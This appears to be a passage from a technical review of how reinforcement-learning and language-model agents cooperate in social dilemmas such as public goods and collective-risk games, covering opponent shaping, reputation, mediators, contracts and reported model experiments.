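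With four players and *m* = 2, the rate is −0.5. If everyone starts by contributing a full unit and each step is a tenth of the gradient, contributions fall by 0.05 a step and reach zero after 20 steps. In each step, a player gains 0.025 from its own cut and loses 0.075 from the other three players' cuts. Each learner's cuts improve its own payoff, given what the others do, yet every learner's payoff falls from 2 to 1. If any one of them contributed more, the group's total payoff would rise by *m* − 1, or 1, per unit contributed.

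Memory of past rounds can reverse the gradient. Suppose the other three players each contribute the average of what the rest of the group contributed in the previous round, a version of proportional tit for tat. If the learner contributes one extra unit, it loses 0.5 now. In the next round the others contribute a third of a unit more each, and this increase then shrinks by a third every round. With a discount factor δ, the learner gets back

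*0.5δ / (1 − 2δ/3)*,

which is more than 0.5 if δ exceeds 0.6. With ten players and the same *m*, δ would have to exceed about 0.88.

This works only if the others already reciprocate, and learners with random policies don't. They may all stop contributing before any of them learns to respond to the others. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found in 1996 that two independent learners end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and later researchers found the same for gradient learners (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). One exception is a 2023 study cited in that paper, in which learners that began with optimistic estimates and trained against copies of themselves found a strategy called Pavlov, the two-player form of All-or-None.

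*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two abrupt jumps in cooperation in public goods games, from none to a moderate level and then to a high one, as the return on contributions changes. Far-sighted players who rarely experiment are more likely to reciprocate. Experiments look like mistakes to the other players. If ten learners have all learned to cooperate but each still chooses at random between two actions 10% of the time, about 40% of rounds contain at least one accidental defection.

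### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

Contributing to a fund is a single move, but most cooperation takes longer. A fisherman who respects a quota has to do so all season, and someone watching him for a minute couldn't tell whether he was cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced a class of games in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies rather than single actions in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

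To test whether a two-player game belongs to this class, researchers select some cooperative and some defecting policies, have them play each other and record the average payoffs. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for a lone defector and *S* for a lone cooperator. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if

*R > P*, *R > S*, *2R > T + S*,

and either *T > R*, so that greed gives a reason to defect, or *P > S*, so that fear does.

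In the first game, Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Removing a rival earns no points directly, but it leaves all the apples to the remaining player. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted longer, and less often when apples were plentiful. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both get a reward if they are close by when one catches it. They hunted together more when the shared reward was larger or when they could be farther apart and still receive it.

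Both games produced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet Leibo and colleagues found a factor that encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack, so the payoff table leaves out something that affects what agents learn. The method also depends on how researchers distinguish cooperation from defection. In Gathering they used the rate of firing, which seems reasonable but would miss an agent that took more than its share without firing.

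Later games brought in larger groups. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. Cleanup is a public goods game, while its companion, Harvest, is a tragedy of the commons. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a version of Cleanup in which a player can also give up one point to take 50 from another.

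Agents that have played only with each other may cooperate through habits that other players don't share. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) therefore built more than 80 test scenarios in which agents play a familiar game with unfamiliar players. The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the agents under test the *focal population* and the unfamiliar players the *background population*.

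### Rewards that include other players' results

One remedy is to change what the agents learn from. Suppose a designer adds the other players' payoffs to each agent's reward, multiplied by a weight *w*. In the public goods game, the gradient becomes

*m/n − 1 + w(n − 1)m/n*,

which is positive if

*w > (n − m) / (m(n − 1))*.

The right-hand side equals the smallest discount factor that sustains contributions under permanent retaliation. With four players and *m* = 2, agents need to value each other's payoffs at more than a third of their own, but they don't need memory or any threat of retaliation.

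With *w* = 1, every agent learns from the group's total reward, which causes two problems. The first is that selfish agents can exploit the others. In a two-player negotiation game, Duque and colleagues trained some agents on summed rewards using PPO, a standard gradient method. These agents did well with each other but never learned to retaliate when selfish PPO agents exploited them. If the agents had different owners, each owner would have a reason to switch to a selfish agent.

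The second is credit assignment, since an agent can't tell from a total reward who earned it. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act as companies and investors in a simulated economy with climate risk. Agents with summed rewards found good policies with up to two companies and two investors, but not with more.

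The designer also needs to know the other agents' rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this requirement by having an agent estimate how good an outcome would be for itself in the other player's position. The agent learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own interests and another that subtracts it, and it switches between them according to how the other player behaves. The method doesn't need equal payoffs, but so far it works only for two players, who must have the same actions and the same kind of game.

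Another approach is to make agents dislike inequality. In a standard version from economics, an agent loses α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them. Suppose everyone contributes equally in the four-player game. For each unit an agent holds back, it saves 0.5 and loses β, so it has no reason to contribute less if β is more than 0.5. It has no reason to contribute more either, because it would fall behind, so any equal level of contribution is then stable, including zero.

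Dislike of inequality can therefore protect cooperation without starting it. Concern for others' payoffs raises contributions from zero, so there is good reason to combine the two. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines them in Cleanup and Harvest, with agents that try to raise others' future rewards and make them more equal.

### Opponent shaping

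Agents can also remain selfish but account for each other's learning. In *opponent shaping*, an agent considers how its own policy will change what the others learn next. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), with a method known as LOLA.

Suppose a single number fixes each player's policy, *θ₁* for player 1 and *θ₂* for player 2, and let *V₁* and *V₂* be their long-run payoffs. An ordinary learner changes *θ₁* to raise *V₁(θ₁, θ₂)*. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

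*V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)*, where *Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂*.

Here *Δθ₂* is the step that player 2 is about to take, and *η* sets its size. The gradient that player 1 follows is then approximately

*∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)*.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The extra term is the product of how much player 2's policy affects player 1's payoff and how much player 1 can change the direction of player 2's learning. In the public goods game without memory, the extra term is zero because a learner's gradient is *m/n* − 1 regardless of what the others do. Shaping another player's learning requires policies that respond to past play. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents learn to play tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

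With *n* players, player *i* needs one extra term for each of the others:

*η Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂²Vⱼ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)*.

The table shows how the work grows. Its last column counts the probabilities in a policy that remembers every player's previous move, plus one probability for the first round.

| Players | Extra terms for the whole group | Probabilities in each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
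| 7 | 42 | 129 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,025 |

Each term is also hard to estimate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main limitations: it assumes the other player's learning rule is known, its estimates of second derivatives vary a lot from sample to sample, and it considers only its immediate effect on the other player's learning.

The prediction can be wrong even with two players. LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary, or *naive*, learner. If both players use LOLA, both assumptions are false, and *COLA* (2022) addresses this inconsistency. In a larger group, player 2's next step may also depend on how player 2 expects player 3 to learn, and so on around the group.

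It is also unclear whom to shape in a group because, as with tit for tat, an agent can't always identify a defector or respond to that player alone. Morri and colleagues therefore restrict their method to two players.

A single shaper has little to offer each player in a large group. Its contribution gives every other player *m/n*, while a player who withholds gains 1 − *m/n*. With two players and *m* = 1.5, these amounts are 0.75 and 0.25, so a shaper can easily make contributing worthwhile. With ten players and *m* = 2, they are 0.2 and 0.8, and no rule followed by one shaper can make steady contributions worthwhile for a learner unless other players respond as well.

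### A cheaper form of shaping

*Advantage Alignment*, the method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues proposed, avoids second derivatives. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces player *i*'s advantage *Aᵢ* with

*Aᵢ + λ · Hᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ*,

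where *Hᵢ* is the sum of player *i*'s own past advantages, with older ones counting for less, and *λ* sets the strength of the effect. If things have gone better than expected for player *i*, *Hᵢ* is positive and the agent favours actions that are good for the others. If they have gone worse, it favours actions that are bad for them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result resembles tit for tat.

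In a group, the same *Hᵢ* multiplies everyone else's advantage, so an agent that has suffered from one defector becomes more inclined to harm all the others equally. The method takes little computation because it doesn't identify who was responsible.

### Recent results with two players

The latest shaping methods need less information about the other player. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to find a learning rule, which they call DUOS. Once trained, DUOS uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. They ran tournaments in five two-player games, scoring the best method in each game 1 and the worst 0. DUOS averaged 0.82, ahead of two earlier shaping methods, SHAPER (0.71) and M-FOS (0.61), and naive learners (0.39).

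In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1%. The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time, not only on its final policy. Two copies of DUOS eventually cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds, so shaping can lead to exploitation or mutual cooperation, depending on the partner. In the most complex game, played on a grid, DUOS's rule turned into ordinary learning and came third of five.

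Weis and colleagues used no special shaping rule. Their agents played half of their 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without knowing which they faced. To do well, an agent had to infer its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made it open to extortion, because a partner could reward it for accepting an unequal deal. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating.

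Across ten training runs, agents from the mixed pool settled on cooperation. They defected when the researchers told them who their partner was or trained them without the fixed strategies. This is good evidence that having to work out the partner's strategy caused the cooperation. It's unclear whether the same process would produce cooperation in a group, where an agent would have to infer several strategies at once and would have less influence on each partner.

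### Which results hold in larger groups

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested LOLA and SHAPER in groups of three, four and five, in four repeated games. With three players, a single SHAPER exploited the naive learners in every game, but total welfare was often higher than when all three players were naive learners. As the groups grew, this advantage over naive learning shrank and in most games disappeared.

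The payoffs may be one reason. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. If the SHAPER cooperates in proportion to how many of the others did, a learner that cooperates gets back 2 points in a pair, 1 in a group of three and only 0.5 in a group of five.

Adding more SHAPERs had mixed effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. When there were more, they exploited the remaining learners too heavily. More SHAPERs helped in Snowdrift, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma because one player can clear the road for everyone, but not in games that required most players to cooperate. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of players. One of these games required three cooperators in groups of both four and five, which made it easier for the larger group. Players choosing at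 random would reach that number 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five.

Advantage Alignment has done better in large groups. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested it in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples are nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two unfamiliar exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfish reference agent scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63. The best alternatives scored 0.94, and PPO with summed rewards scored 0.39. The researchers chose the best of ten trained agents for this test, so a typical one may do worse.

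Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with PPO agents in the climate simulation, using five companies and three investors. They first made prevention 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise there was hardly any dilemma. As in the public goods game, a dilemma requires a return large enough to benefit the group but too small to benefit the company that pays. Some of the PPO agents had strong incentives to invest in green companies. The Advantage Alignment agents finished with the most wealth and tied for the lowest climate risk while spending less on prevention. The method continued to work with up to ten agents.

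All the companies in that experiment shared one policy, and all the investors shared another. The orchard agents, apart from the exploiters, were also copies of one another. These experiments show that Advantage Alignment can produce cooperation among seven or more agents with a common policy, but not that separately trained agents would cooperate. There is also some doubt about the method because Lee and colleagues excluded it from their tournaments after their version failed to reproduce its published results.

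### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that haven't trained together can fail to cooperate even when they have the same goal. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. But if each trained only with copies of itself, one may have learned to keep left and the other to keep right, and they will collide. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents that always succeeded with copies of themselves could fail every time with new teammates.

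One remedy is to train with many different partners, though this gave little advantage in the same paper's test on teams of agents with different abilities. Ordinary independent learners coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. This suggests that some tasks give agents little opportunity to develop private habits. On such tasks, an agent that learns its own part well may not need to know much about its teammates.

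In other recent work, agents adapt to a partner during play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, instead of training one policy to suit every partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt from a record of past play alone, also in a two-player cooking game.

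These teams share a single reward, so a new partner may be confusing but has no reason to cheat. In a social dilemma, an agent also has to decide whether an unexpected move is an unfamiliar habit or a defection. If it retaliates against a habit, it may lose a willing partner, and if it tolerates a defection, it invites more. The Commons Harvest test included both strangers and a reason to exploit, but the strangers were always exploiters. A group of separately trained agents, all willing to cooperate but with different habits, would better test whether agents can tell habits from defections.

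## How language-model agents behave in group dilemmas

Language models from different companies are trained separately, but they can play a new game together without further training. Each model receives the rules in its prompt and plays according to the tendencies it already has. Researchers can therefore put several models in the same game and see whether they cooperate.

### How researchers run a test

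A program sends each agent the rules as text, including the number of players, the available actions and the payoffs. The agent replies with a choice, often after some written reasoning. The program extracts each agent's choice and calculates the payoffs. In a repeated game, it adds the results to the next round's prompt. The agents have no other memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers decide how much history each one has.

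Studies differ in how much of the game's history they show agents and in how agents choose their actions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, showed agents the last five rounds but relabelled the players every round, so agents couldn't track any one player over time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, usually showed three rounds. They also asked agents for a probability for each action and had a program draw an action from those probabilities, because language models are poor at choosing at random. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, showed every past contribution but not the running total, which agents had to work out themselves.

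### What can distort the results

Prompts can tell agents what to aim for. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and GPT-4o withheld its contribution about 80% of the time in their three-player public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal, and in their game GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of its 20 tokens on average and never free-rode. Their game also had repeated rounds and let agents reward or punish each other, so the stated goal may explain only part of the difference. A cooperation rate for GPT-4o means little unless the reader also knows the prompt and the rules.

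The famous games also appear in models' training data. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and labelled the actions A0 and A1, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified one as a classic prisoner's dilemma and then defected. An agent that recognises a game may be repeating the textbook answer, so hiding the name isn't enough. A more informative test is to change the payoffs and see whether the choices change with them.

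Many tests also use copies of one model for all the players. Suppose one kind of agent always contributes 2 units, while another contributes 2 in the first round and then copies the average of the others. In a group of six agents of either kind, everyone would contribute 2 in every round. Among free riders, though, the first kind would keep contributing and the second would stop. A high cooperation rate among copies therefore doesn't show that an agent responds to what others do. To test that, an experimenter has to give it partners who behave differently.

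### Reasoning models as free riders

In GovSim, an early test of groups presented by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, agents took from a shared resource, as in the tragedy of the commons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that smaller models consistently depleted the resource despite good intentions. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

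Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied contributions instead. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions and chose how much to contribute to its common fund. The organiser multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members. Members of one institution could then use 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other. If everyone joined that institution, each agent earned 52 tokens a round when all contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed, including the 20 extra tokens.

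| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
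| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less on average than the four conventional models. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that free-riding was the best strategy for personal gain in the institution without sanctions. The researchers ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they could afford to run only once.

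o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, and at medium effort it never free-rode, which doesn't fit the conclusion that more reasoning means less cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of reasoning from those of other features of the company's training. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini is firmer, because it largely persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and retold the rules as a story.

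The distinction is even less clear among newer models. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four dilemmas once each, with no way to make agreements. Five of them defected almost every time, including Qwen3-30B and a version of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The models were told to maximise their own points, which may explain much of the defection, since defecting was the correct way to do that.

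### Contributions that ignore the risk

In a public goods game played once, a player always earns more by contributing nothing. Huynh and colleagues used a *collective-risk dilemma*, in which the best choice depends on the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

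An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group, on average, only if

*20 > 40(1 − p)*, or *p > ½*.

Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at any risk *p* below certainty, because no player can reach 120 alone. Reaching exactly 120 is also an equilibrium if nobody contributes more than 40*p*, because a player who contributes *x* keeps 40 − *x* and would keep 40(1 − *p*) on average by contributing nothing.

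Each of five models played 110 games against copies of itself, ten at each of 11 risk levels from zero to certainty. All except Grok 4.20 contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this, because a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing. As the table's first column of results shows, four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. Risk aversion can't explain that, because contributing at zero risk costs the contributor and helps nobody. The other columns come from games in which agents were told that only their own final payoff mattered.

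| Model | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints didn't reduce any model's contributions. At zero risk, neutral wording made little difference, but stating a selfish goal had a much larger effect on Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Even with a selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk.

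Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more on average at each risk level, yet they kept contributing about the same amount.

Groups with the same success rate can also end with very different payoffs. Gemini and Grok groups reached the target in every game, but Gemini agents ended with an average of 20 units and Grok agents with only 5, because Grok agents kept contributing after their group had reached the target. Qwen groups reached the target in 2% of games. Qwen agents typically contributed 2 units a round until the last round, when almost all contributed nothing.

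### What different partners reveal

Huynh and colleagues also placed one agent beside five partners that followed fixed scripts. Partners that always contributed 4 reached the target by the end of round six without the agent's help, and when the partners always contributed nothing, the agent couldn't reach it alone. The agent's best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did so. The agents played only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best response was the usual equal share.

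An agent can't know its partners' scripts at the start, so some early contributions may be a reasonable way to learn about them. Contributions after the outcome is settled are harder to justify. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna agents contributed at most 1.1 units a game on average, while Qwen agents contributed 8 to 12 and Grok agents 11 to 16. Some of these late contributions may have come from poor arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

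The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, so these agents did adapt to their partners, though not in the way that would have earned the most. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5% of the variation, compared with half for a player who always chose the best response.

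Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini agents usually contribute exactly the equal share, so one missing contribution in the last round leaves the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. At 90% risk, a Qwen agent that keeps those 2 units lowers its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and each Gemini agent's from 20 to 2. Claude and Grok groups contributed more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

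Generous agents led their partners to contribute less. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent contributed only 10.5 units on average when it played with five Grok agents. Claude and Gemini agents also fell below the equal share in such groups, mainly because they stopped contributing once the pool was full.

### Comparisons with people

The collective-risk game has the same rules as a human experiment that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Huynh and colleagues report that human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Claude, Gemini and Grok groups almost always reached it, whatever the risk. They did better than people when the risk was high, but when it was low they paid more for protection than it was worth.

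*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found a similar insensitivity in a two-player game with the same payoffs as an earlier human experiment. In that experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed.

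The evidence is thin because each model played only one 100-round trial per condition. In the changing-partner condition, the model also faced an agent without memory, so only the fixed-partner games closely match the human experiment. Qwen's score of 300 points in each condition means its opponents always cooperated too, so the trials don't show how it would respond to a defector.

The seven-player public goods study is less suitable for comparing agents with people because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an earlier human experiment, and some of their human figures cover only that experiment's final rounds.

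### Repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways to make cooperation an equilibrium among selfish players. They proved that each can sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation do this only if another round is likely enough, and reputation also needs detailed records. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so these methods make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

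When a game is repeated, players can retaliate as described earlier, provided they can see each other's choices and don't know which round is the last. Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 80%. In both their prisoner's dilemma and their three-player public goods game, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 50%.

With *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see how their new partners behaved before. A player who defects now may later meet partners who refuse to cooperate. But players can't tell from a record why someone defected, so a player who refused to help a known cheat would look just like a cheat.

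The proof deals with this by starting each player in good standing. Players lose that standing only if they fail to cooperate when all their current partners are in good standing. To apply this rule, a player needs to know about a partner's earlier partners, their partners before that, and so on. The records must also be accurate, and a cheat must not be able to start again under a new name.

### Sanctions

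Tewolde and colleagues didn't test sanctions, so the evidence on sanctions comes from Guzman Piedrahita's study. Suppose all seven agents belong to the sanctioning institution and six contribute everything. If the seventh keeps all 20 of its tokens, it gains 15.4 tokens compared with contributing them. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, so if the other six spend one each, the free rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute.

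A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient only 1, so each of the six would have to spend 3 tokens on a contributor to make the same difference. The agents could afford this, because if every member gave 3 tokens to each of the others, everyone would spend 18 and receive 18.

As with the fines described earlier, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so selfish agents will impose sanctions only if later rounds give them a reason to. Members also need to see each other's contributions, and the rules must ensure that penalties take effect.

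With every model, agents gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o agents hardly punished at all. Each punishment destroyed 4 tokens in total, whereas a reward only moved a token from one agent to another. High-effort o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round from their contributions alone. They earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. The gap of about 10.5 tokens corresponds to between two and three punishment tokens per agent per round.

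The researchers didn't run a version without the sanctioning institution, so we can't tell how much cooperation it caused. Medium-effort o3-mini agents joined the institution in every round but contributed only 11.1 tokens on average.

### Mediators

A *mediator* is a program that acts for any player who delegates to it. Everyone knows its plan beforehand, and its choices depend on how many players delegate.

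In Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, each of three players gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If all three delegate to a good mediator, it contributes for everyone; otherwise it withholds. If the other two have delegated, the third gets 1.5 by delegating and only 1 by refusing. Delegating never leaves a player worse off than withholding independently.

The mediator must contribute only if all three players delegate. If it contributed when only two delegated, those two would get 1 each and the outsider would get 2, so everyone would prefer to be the outsider. Delegation must also be binding, because otherwise a player could wait for the others to delegate and then withdraw.

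### Contracts

A *contract* changes the payoffs by requiring players to pay one another according to what they do. In the same public goods game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, after counting their share of the return. Suppose a contract requires each player to pay 0.5 to every other player who contributes. A contributor then receives 1 in total from the other two, so contributing raises their payoff by 0.5, whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1.5.

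A contract needs someone to verify the players' actions and enforce the payments. In the experiment, every player also had to sign it. The players had to share something they all valued, as with side payments in coalition theory.

### How well the rules worked

Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of their six models three times. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the group voted, and one of the most popular proposals took effect. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, with 0% for universal defection and 100% for full cooperation. The overall average also includes the *traveller's dilemma*, in which two sellers try to undercut each other, and a game about trusting a business partner with an investment.

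| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Public goods, 3 players | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% |

Every rule except contracts worked much less well in the three-player game. The two games have similar incentives, because in both, cooperating gives others a total of twice what the cooperator gives up. But the games differ in their descriptions as well as their number of players, so group size may not explain the whole gap.

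Adding a third player can make cooperation through a mediator harder, because one player's refusal to delegate is enough to stop a strict mediator from cooperating. GPT-4o agents often failed to delegate, and across every combination of six models, GPT-4o appears in 31% of pairs and 42% of groups of three. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agents also tended to propose poor mediators for the three-player game. By contrast, 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did.

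The overall gain from contracts was not always shared evenly, and one member could lose even when the group total was high. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between the three repetitions, so they don't establish that Claude is generally bad at contracts.

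Reputation performed poorly even though the proof shows it has the same potential as the other rules. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. More detailed records didn't help, although the proof relies on them. This may be because the models handled the long, nested histories badly.

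But the agents could coordinate under the same reputation rules when they had less reason to cheat. In a stag hunt, where joining the hunt is the best choice if the other player joins too, they earned at least 4.89 of a possible 5 points. The main difficulty may therefore have been deciding whom to trust when defection was tempting.

### Pressure to adopt profitable strategies

Users may replace an agent with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating the shares 1,000 times. At each step,

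*new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)*.

When one model earns half a point more than another, the ratio of their shares grows by about 5% at each step. If the gap lasted for 100 steps, the ratio would grow almost 150-fold. Small but persistent differences in payoff can therefore eliminate a model.

Without a rule to support cooperation, this pressure reduced the average gain from 7% to 2%. When the rules made cooperation profitable, the gain rose from 59% to 99% with repetition and reached about 100% with mediators or contracts. The researchers couldn't run the calculation for reputation. GPT-4o, which performed worst overall, tended to become less common, leaving more agents that could use the rules successfully.

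Huynh and colleagues found that population size also matters. Two players in the same collective-risk game face the same danger, so whichever contributes less has the higher expected payoff unless catastrophe is certain. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation of higher earners favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models.

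When 30 agents mixed across groups, an agent could also imitate members of more successful groups. Selection then favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk, but still favoured Qwen at 10%. It switched to Gemini with as few as seven or eight agents, but not when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

Both teams calculated these changes from games that the models had already played. No agent learned anything, so the results describe a market in which users switch between existing models. A developer could instead train a model to find weaknesses in a particular mediator or contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future research.

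## When agents cooperate at the expense of others

When both prisoners stay silent, they do better than if both had confessed, but the police lose their case, and the payoff table leaves out that loss. Likewise, the games in which Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts included no outsiders who could lose when the players cooperated. In a market, however, a coalition often gains at others' expense.

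### Games in partition function form

A characteristic function doesn't account for how the players outside a coalition group themselves. *Games in partition function form*, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963 and Rapoport covered in his 1970 book, include this information. A partition function *v(S; P)* gives the total that coalition *S* earns when the players are grouped as in partition *P*.

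Suppose three identical firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. A firm that produces *q* while the others produce *R* in total earns *q*(1 − *q* − *R*), which is highest when *q* = (1 − *R*)/2. With *m* independent sellers, each therefore produces 1/(*m* + 1) in equilibrium. The price is also 1/(*m* + 1), so each seller earns 1/(*m* + 1)². Firms that merge act as one seller and split its profit equally.

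| Who acts together | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/16 each | 9/32 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/18 each for 1 and 2, 1/9 for 3 | 2/9 |
| All three | 1/2 | 1/12 each | 1/8 |

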